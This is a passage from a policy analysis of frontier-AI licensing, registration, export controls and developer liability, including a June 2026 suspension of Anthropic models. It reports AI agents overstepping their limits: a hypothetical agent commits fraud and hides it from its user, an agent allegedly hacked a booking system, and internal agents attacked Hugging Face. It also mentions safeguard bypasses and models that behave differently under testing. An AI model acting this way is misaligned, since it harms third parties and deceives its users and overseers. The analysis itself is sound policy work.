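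An official would have 90 days to review the results and could prohibit the release if the developer had "insufficiently mitigated" the risks. The official would have to explain the refusal, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

However, the review is optional, and the bill does not expressly require the developer to wait for it to finish. The department could have added a waiting period by regulation. Without one, a developer might have released its model the day after sending its notice. The bill therefore resembles the drug law of 1938 more than that of 1962. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found an even weaker default in another proposal, under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. Developers may release their models if CAISI misses the deadline,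 so the requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up.

A licence can also carry conditions. *Certified Safe* ends with a deployment card stating how the company may provide the model and which safeguards it must maintain. An official worried about biological weapons could allow a hosted service, require identity checks for customers who want help with virology, and forbid publication of the weights. Such conditions make both kinds of mistake smaller because the official does not have to choose between a complete ban and unrestricted release.

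Renewal is harder for AI than for medicine. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, but developers update models constantly, and users make old ones more capable by connecting them to new tools. The researchers writing in 2023 suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment about every three months. A regulator also needs a rule for which updates require a new application. If every update does, developers will hesitate to fix small flaws, but if hardly any do, a company could replace most of a model under its old licence. The Senate bill has no procedure for renewing a licence or for reopening the decision once a model is on the market.

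The penalties in these bills apply to individuals. The Senate bill could have sent anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model to prison for up to ten years, and fined companies up to $1 million a day. According to Wilkins, the Ban Superintelligence Act provides for 20-year prison sentences and ten-year bans from the industry. Few engineers would risk prison to release a model early, even if their company could easily afford the fine.

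### How much an official can know

A licensing law must also set how sure an official has to be before granting a license. In a typical drug trial, the FDA accepts a result if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing it. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. For advanced pancreatic cancer, they concluded that the best threshold was about ten times as high, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. By the same reasoning, the standard should be very strict where a wrong approval could help someone make a biological weapon.

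Strict proof that a safeguard works takes a great deal of testing. If the safeguard never fails in *n* independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million attempts therefore takes about three million attempts without a failure. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack the tester thought of, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

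Critics of licensing add that officials know less than the companies they would judge. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why this gap is unusually wide for AI. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, or use published chemistry to predict what a drug will do. But nobody outside the leading companies can afford to build a frontier model and experiment on it, and even the developers have no settled science for deciding which dangers to test for or what result is good enough.

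Licensing narrows the gap between what officials and developers know, because an applicant must provide access and evidence to get permission. But the applicant can't supply knowledge it doesn't have. If neither side knows how to test for a danger, the official must either refuse every model or approve models on weak evidence. A first licensing law would therefore do better to cover a few dangers for which reasonably good tests exist, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws, than to demand general proof of safety.

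Officials may also come to rely on the applicant's word. *Certified Safe* takes the FAA's system as its model, but the FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Boeing did not fully explain to the FAA how powerful a new flight-control system had become. The aircraft entered service in 2017, and two crashes within five months of each other killed 346 people. Both happened abroad, so they do not appear in the American safety record that *Certified Safe* cites.

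Regulators can limit this kind of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. They can make officials wait before taking jobs with applicants, move reviewers between companies and ask outside experts to repeat some of the tests. The MONITOR Act's independent verifiers might help, but if developers choose and pay them, the verifiers will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Illinois. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes one response, in which the government licenses the verifiers and can supervise their work. But there are only a handful of large developers, so losing one client could still ruin a verifier. It would be safer for the regulator to assign verifiers and collect the fees itself.

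### Approving the dangerous and delaying the useful

An official can make the mistake of approving something dangerous or delaying something useful. A dangerous approval has identifiable victims and leads to hearings in Congress. People hurt by a delay usually never learn that the product could have helped them, so officials have more reason to fear approving something dangerous.

Researchers have estimated the harm from approving dangerous drugs and from keeping useful ones off the market. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more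 than half after a 1962 law tightened approval requirements. Other economists attributed part of the fall to a shortage of promising discoveries. Peltzman put the net loss to patients at between 5% and 10% of what they spent on drugs.

The best comparison comes from a change in how fast the FDA reviewed drugs. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Spending more on reviewers was therefore worthwhile. But the deadlines had a drawback. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved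 at other times.

Mistakes in nuclear licensing are rarer and larger. In February 2011 Japanese regulators allowed the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years. A month later a tsunami led to meltdowns at three of the plant's reactors. By 2016 the government estimated the cost at ¥21.5 trillion, close to $190 billion. That is about the cost of the AI catastrophe in the earlier worked example.

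Cautious nuclear regulation has also caused expense, delay and, by one estimate, deaths. NuScale, an American company with a design for a small reactor, spent about $500 million preparing its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and waited about six years for the design to be certified. After Fukushima, Japan kept most of its other reactors shut while regulators applied new rules. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died from the cold than from the accident itself. In 2024 Congress told the American commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

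For a frontier model, the comparison depends on how much a review prevents and how long it takes. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it is worthwhile if

*s · p · h > v · t*,

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *h* is the harm it would do, *s* is the share of that risk the review removes, *v* is the yearly value of the new model over what people already use, and *t* is the delay in years. In the earlier example, halving a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe was worth $1 billion. Suppose a review achieves the same.

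| Yearly value of the new model | Cost of a 30-day delay | Cost of a 90-day delay | Worthwhile if the review saves $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.16 billion | $0.49 billion | At either length |
| $10 billion | $0.82 billion | $2.47 billion | At 30 days only |
| $20 billion | $1.64 billion | $4.93 billion | At neither length |

Only the time the review adds counts as delay. If the developer would have spent 60 days on its own tests and officials worked alongside it, a 90-day review would add only 30 days. This is a good argument for following the model during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, rather than starting the review when the developer is ready to sell. If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the same review would save $5 billion, which is more than the cost of delay in every entry in the table.

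### Small developers and open models

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal made many people suspicious, because a licence that costs the market leader little can keep competitors out. In September 2026, Schiff was glad to see the biggest AI companies "clamoring for regulation", but a critic of licensing might worry that they want it for that reason.

The objection that licensing favors established companies is partly right. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 4% of annual revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.2% from one with $10 billion. A delay also hurts a young company more, since it may have only enough money to last a year. The compute threshold exempts most small companies, but a new competitor strong enough to threaten the leaders would probably be above it.

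Governments can reduce the burden of licensing with subsidies and lower fees, as the FDA does by waiving the fee for a small company's first application. The U.S. Senate bill stated that new requirements should not keep out new entrants, and it offered developers technical help but no money. If a law covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the effect on competition is a reason to keep reviews short and cheap, but not a strong reason to have no reviews unless the dangers are small.

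Developers who publish their weights have a more serious complaint. The Senate bill expressly counted open release as deployment. An official can license a hosted service for six months and review the results, but revoking a licence does not recall weights that people have already downloaded. The official must therefore treat publication as permanent, and would refuse it more often. With each refusal, independent researchers would lose a model whose internals they could study, and small businesses would lose a cheap alternative to the large companies' services.

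A regulator could soften this by approving a hosted version first and allowing the weights to be published later, once months of use had revealed no serious danger. That would slow open developers down without banning them. It would not stop Americans from downloading weights published in China.

### China's filing system

China requires approval before release, although it calls the procedure a filing. Its rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Before offering the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file documents with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the documents and test the model with their own questions. The service may launch only after it passes, and the regulator publishes lists of approved services. Companies that build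 a product on another company's approved model go through a shorter local registration.

A technical standard issued in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for "secure". The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining the state to discrimination and breach of copyright. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from a list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

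China's regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. These figures count only successful filings, so they omit companies that gave up and don't measure how long the others waited. They show that a government can run a permission system for AI without stopping the industry. Chinese developers have become the leading publishers of open weights under this system.

The system is a poor guide to preventing catastrophes, though. Its tests mostly cover content, much of it political. A 95% refusal rate may be enough for censorship, but if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asked 20 times for help with a weapon would have a 64% chance of getting it at least once. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, and the Hugging Face attack began in such a system.

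### Free speech and prior restraint

An American government could not copy the Chinese tests, because the First Amendment would bar it from refusing permission over political opinions. A narrower licence might also be challenged, because American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens.

The closest precedents concern encryption software, which Americans once needed a licence to export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician's source code, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but said judges should also weigh what the code can do.

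Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an author's ideas. A model's answers look more like speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. A licence would have a fair chance in court if it depended on whether a model can break into computers or help to grow a pathogen, but not if it depended on whether the model's answers are misleading or offensive.

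Procedure would matter as well. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the U.S. Senate bill would probably fail it, because a review, a second review and an appeal, all inside the Commerce Department, could take 90 days each before any judge saw the case. A future bill could reduce this risk with little downside by setting shorter deadlines and sending disputed refusals straight to a court.

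### Registration as a lighter alternative

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in July 2023 that governments should learn what developers are building before deciding what to forbid. Under their plan, a developer would have to register its most advanced models in order to deploy them in a country. Hadfield lists what the developer would disclose:

- the model's size, and the computing power and amount of data used to train it
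- the nature and sources of that data
- the tests the developer has run on the model's behaviour and safety
- what the developer knows about the model's abilities and risks

The model would not have to pass any test. The developer would face penalties for omitting information or lying, and the government would keep the information confidential. This requires much more disclosure than New York's statement, which covers the company's identity and ownership. The original FRONTIER Act was closer to New York's approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would have created a public federal register of large frontier developers and required them to disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department.

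The most unusual feature of Hadfield's plan is that businesses would have to check that a model has a valid registration before using it, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. The check might run automatically with each request. If officials learned of a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and the model would lose its lawful business customers almost at once, though criminals would ignore the rule. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted lawful business customers. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads open weights for its own internal use should have to check.

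Registration avoids several of the objections to licensing. It adds almost no delay and costs little, so it should not do much to protect the largest companies from competition. Officials can start before they know how to test for every danger, and they could compare filings from all developers. If one company disclosed an alarming ability in its model, officials could ask the others whether they had looked for it.

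If the regulator can suspend a registration, however, registration becomes a power to block a model only after it goes on sale. A dangerous model would be on sale from the day it was registered until somebody read the file and understood it, which would be too late if the developer had published the weights. Registration, like a licence to release, would also not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

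Hadfield expects the register's staff to build the expertise that any later regulator would need. If several years of filings showed that a particular test predicted real misuse, a legislature could make passing that test a condition of registration, which would turn the register into a licensing system.

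## Export controls used as a licence requirement in June 2026

Congress has not passed any of these licensing bills, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department required one company to get a licence for two AI models that were already in use. It did this by private letter, under laws meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the US government arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company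 to apply for an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, as News Times (2026) reported. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) adds that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

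### How a letter can create a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters can check to see whether a product needs a licence.

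In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

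Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The first, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

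The military-intelligence regulation, published by BIS, requires officials to review licence applications "with a presumption of denial". Anthropic could apply, but a licence would be very hard to get, so the order was close to a ban that would last until the department changed its position.

The power to impose interim controls applies to technology that the government has already identified as needing control, and the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the identification process to include a period for public comment. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Both models had been out for three days, and nothing in the public record before 12 June suggests that the department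 had asked for comments on either.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law can apply to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in Texas, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, including refugees.

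The rule clearly fits a foreign engineer who handles a model's weights at Anthropic's offices. It fits a customer much less well, because the customer receives answers to questions but never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the human-readable source code from it.

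BIS had also told companies, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

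The government could reply that access does transfer part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also suggests that some answers might be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item such as software for cyberattacks. This argument could justify controlling the dangerous answers. It justifies blocking every answer, including help with a tax return, only if Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

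Even if remote use is an export, the order's worldwide scope is hard to explain. The military-intelligence regulation concerns about a dozen countries, but the order covered a Canadian hospital as well as a Chinese spy agency. The department could argue that a spy can easily open an account in Canada, but Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

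The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston, but not Americans. Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, because an internet address gives a rough location but not a nationality.

Business customers made the task harder. If a company in Ohio has built Fable 5 into a tool that its staff and contractors use to answer complaints, Anthropic can see that a request came from the company's account, but not who typed it or whether an automated agent sent it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business might have to check every internal tool that passes requests to a controlled model. The order allowed no time for such a check, which could take months.

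The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein notes that this could have kept some researchers away from the models just when the government wanted the company to fix them.

A licence for a short list of named organisations is much easier to obey. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the group comprised more than 100 American institutions. The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again before the one built for the public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

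### What a court could review

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and a court can strike down a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The 2018 act, as published by govinfo, exempts export controls from the general statutory provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with narrow exceptions.

A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such claims are difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged an export restriction imposed under the same act. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction, holding that the company had to show a violation of a clear and mandatory statutory command. The judges could not review whether the evidence was good enough.

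Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that no statute authorised the order and asked the court to cancel it. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left a judge little practical reason to decide the case. A letter of this kind can cause large losses and be withdrawn before a court has time to examine it.

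### What changed before the controls ended

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to help find software flaws. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence could exploit the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

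Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It described the flaws as minor and said other public models could find them too. The company wanted Congress to give the government a blocking power through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this order did not meet that standard.

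Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to have been the only reason for lifting the controls. Anthropic also reported that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the government has published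 nothing that contradicts them.

Anthropic made four promises about its future conduct:

- to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about significant ways around the safeguards and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

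Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his withdrawal letter, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he reserved the right to require a licence again "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". No statute obliges Anthropic to keep these commitments, but it would risk another shutdown by breaking them. The commitments also apply to models that did not exist when the dispute began, so they work much like the conditions of a company licence.

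### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and, according to an Axios source, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

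OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said it did not want to release future models this way.

On 7 July, after further testing by CAISI, a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's public launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing and was signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The official was probably right about the law, but OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission. It delayed a major product for 13 days, let officials approve its customers, and launched after they finished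 testing.

Officials spent weeks considering which customers should have GPT-5.6 before it went on sale on 9 July. The attack on Hugging Face that began the same day came from OpenAI's own agents, inside the company, rather than from a customer.

Companies have had good reason to keep cooperating since then. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not follow the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). The evidence that officials have cleared particular models since GPT-5.6 is less direct. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising existing practice, which suggests they believe informal approval has continued. A developer that expects an order may comply before anyone writes one, which would leave little public trace.

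### Emergency, licensing or retaliation

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The argument is that if a flaw might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and debate the technical details later. Semafor also reports that officials were worried about links to China at a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry fits the legal ground they cited. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

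This is a reasonable defence of a suspension lasting a few days, but a weaker one of a suspension lasting 18 days, during which the department published no evidence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. New information could have justified a change of mind, but the department never explained what had changed. The shutdown also took the models away from people who defend computer systems, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the models to be restored. If attackers could get the same help from other models, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the order did little to improve safety.

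Others suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the administration asked OpenAI for similar restraint two weeks later, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not its only aim. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, though the administration said Anthropic had already refused a request. The officials' motives remain unclear.

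The government's actions are much clearer than its motive. Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence, the secretary then decided who could use the models, and the government lifted the restriction in exchange for promises about future releases. This was licensing without a statute designed for it. Even if the facts justified the June order, it could still have been a poor way to license AI.

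### The letter compared with a statutory licence

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a security review agency with powers set by Congress. The agency would review models before release and could act quickly if a serious threat appeared later. The table compares this plan and the 2024 Senate bill with what happened in June 2026.

| | Letter to Anthropic | 2024 Senate bill | Rasser's proposed agency |
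|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, three days after release | Up to 90 days, before release | 30 days before release; 72 hours in an emergency |
| Notice | No published test or criteria | Federal evaluation known in advance | Scheduled review |
| Reasons | General legal grounds in a private letter | Explanation of any refusal | Written findings, with an unclassified version |
| Appeal | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | Second review, then the Secretary of Commerce | Court review |

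The letter's advantage was speed. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, as they would an ordinary export licence application, and said that no such review was required. A 90-day review before release would not help with a weakness discovered afterwards, so a licensing law would also need an emergency power.

Congress could let the agency act just as quickly and still require it to give reasons soon afterwards. Under Rasser's plan, an emergency order would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, and it would lapse if the agency missed the deadline. This deadline would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because the June order lasted only 18 days. The plan would have made a larger difference by allowing the agency to choose a milder remedy. For a narrow way around a model's safeguards, Rasser would require a repair and closer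 monitoring while customers kept using the model.

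## Liability: making developers pay for harm

The administration that sent Anthropic the June letter says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers are less sure that existing law is adequate for this. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays when an agent misbehaves, or how careful a developer has to be.

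### One claim, step by step

Weil gives an example that current law handles badly. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities, sends phishing emails that trick people into revealing passwords, and hides all this from the user. Suppose one victim is a dentist who loses $40,000 and sues the company that developed the model. She has to show that each part of her case is more likely true than not.

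Under negligence, the dentist must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. People generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others physically. Courts are much less willing to let a stranger sue over purely financial loss, because one mistake could then lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. She has lost only money, so her case could fail at this step. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot would not have this problem.

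If she gets past that, she has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Weil thinks this may be impossible, since the developer may have used every established safety technique. The plaintiff can at least demand the company's internal documents. If they show that engineers wanted the agent to ask the user before emailing strangers in bulk, and that managers refused because customers would find it annoying, a jury might well call the refusal unreasonable.

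Product liability depends on the product rather than the developer's conduct. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The confirmation step could be that alternative, and the dentist would not have to prove that anyone was careless in rejecting it. In practice, arguments about negligence and defective design are often similar, because both compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents.

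American law also imposes strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If judges put AI agents in that category, the dentist would not need to find a missing precaution or a defect. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Product liability and strict liability for dangerous activities developed mainly around physical injury and property damage, so neither would easily cover her $40,000.

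| What the victim must prove | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The developer omitted a reasonable precaution | No | No |
| Defect | No | Yes, often by showing a safer design | No |
| Causation | The omission caused the harm | The defect caused the harm | The activity caused the harm |

Causation is easier to test for software than for most accidents. An engineer can give the agent the same instruction 1,000 times with the confirmation step and 1,000 times without it. Suppose the agent commits fraud in 12 runs without the step and one with it. The step would have prevented 11 in 12 frauds, so there is a 92% chance that it would have protected the dentist, and she has proved causation. If the step reduced the number only to seven, the chance would be 42% and most courts would award her nothing. Every other victim in her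 position would lose for the same reason, even though the step would have prevented five in 12 frauds.

Such a test requires a copy of the model and good records of what the agent did. Without them, the dentist could ask the jury to infer a fault from what happened. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could reasonably infer a fault when an autonomous car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. An agent that commits fraud without being told to seems comparable.

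The developer might then argue that the dentist was careless to answer the email. Most states reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault, so if a jury put 20% of the blame on her, she would receive $32,000. The developer's terms of service would probably not affect her claim, because she never agreed to them. A bigger obstacle is the cost of suing. A lawyer who took a third of the $40,000 would earn about $13,000, which would hardly pay for the experts, so her claim is practical only if many victims sue together.

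### Agents, misuse and modified models

If a human assistant had sent the emails, the assistant would be liable and the employer might be too. But an AI agent has no legal personality and no money. The main American hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when no person wanted the break-in. Stanciuc reports that Weil warned an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody legally responsible.

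A negligent defendant normally pays only for kinds of harm it could have foreseen. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes foreseeability and causation as the points on which AI most strains the law, because models can fail in unpredictable ways. The defence that a harm was unforeseeable should weaken with every public incident. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. After cases like that and the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen that an agent might break into a computer system to finish a task.

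Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would fill the gap more directly. The dentist would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If she proved both, the developer would have to pay. For wrongs that depend on a state of mind, such as fraud, a court would presume the intent it would infer from the same conduct by a human, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

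If the user had instead told the agent to steal, they would plainly be liable, but might have no money or be impossible to find. The dentist could still sue the developer, who would argue that the user's crime was the real cause. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant should have guarded against that crime. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious misuse. Kierans and colleagues favour the rule for nuclear plants, which makes operators liable for harm by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures.

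That rule suits a hosted model better than a downloaded one, because a developer that processes every request has a chance to notice a fraud. But a developer may be liable for downloaded copies too. The Future of Life Institute's *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a bill that would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. People routinely strip the safeguards from published models, so a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. Companies that publish weights would therefore remain responsible for many of the most dangerous altered versions.

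### What courts have decided

The best-known American case involves a chatbot rather than an agent that takes actions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging that the app was defectively designed for children and had contributed to his death.

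In May 2025 the judge allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing age check could therefore support a product claim, but an offensive opinion from a character probably could not. To decide whether the case could continue, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death.

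In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". In one of the first, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury would have to decide whether a teenager's evasion of the safeguards was foreseeable, and whether better safeguards would have changed what happened.

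When Drug and Device Law (2025), a legal blog, reviewed the chatbot litigation in December 2025, no court had yet ruled on liability in such a case. Courts had reached final decisions in some disputes over false statements:

- In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund policy. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.
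- In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors, and found that the host had shown neither negligence nor any recoverable loss.
- In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. It rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves, as Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes.

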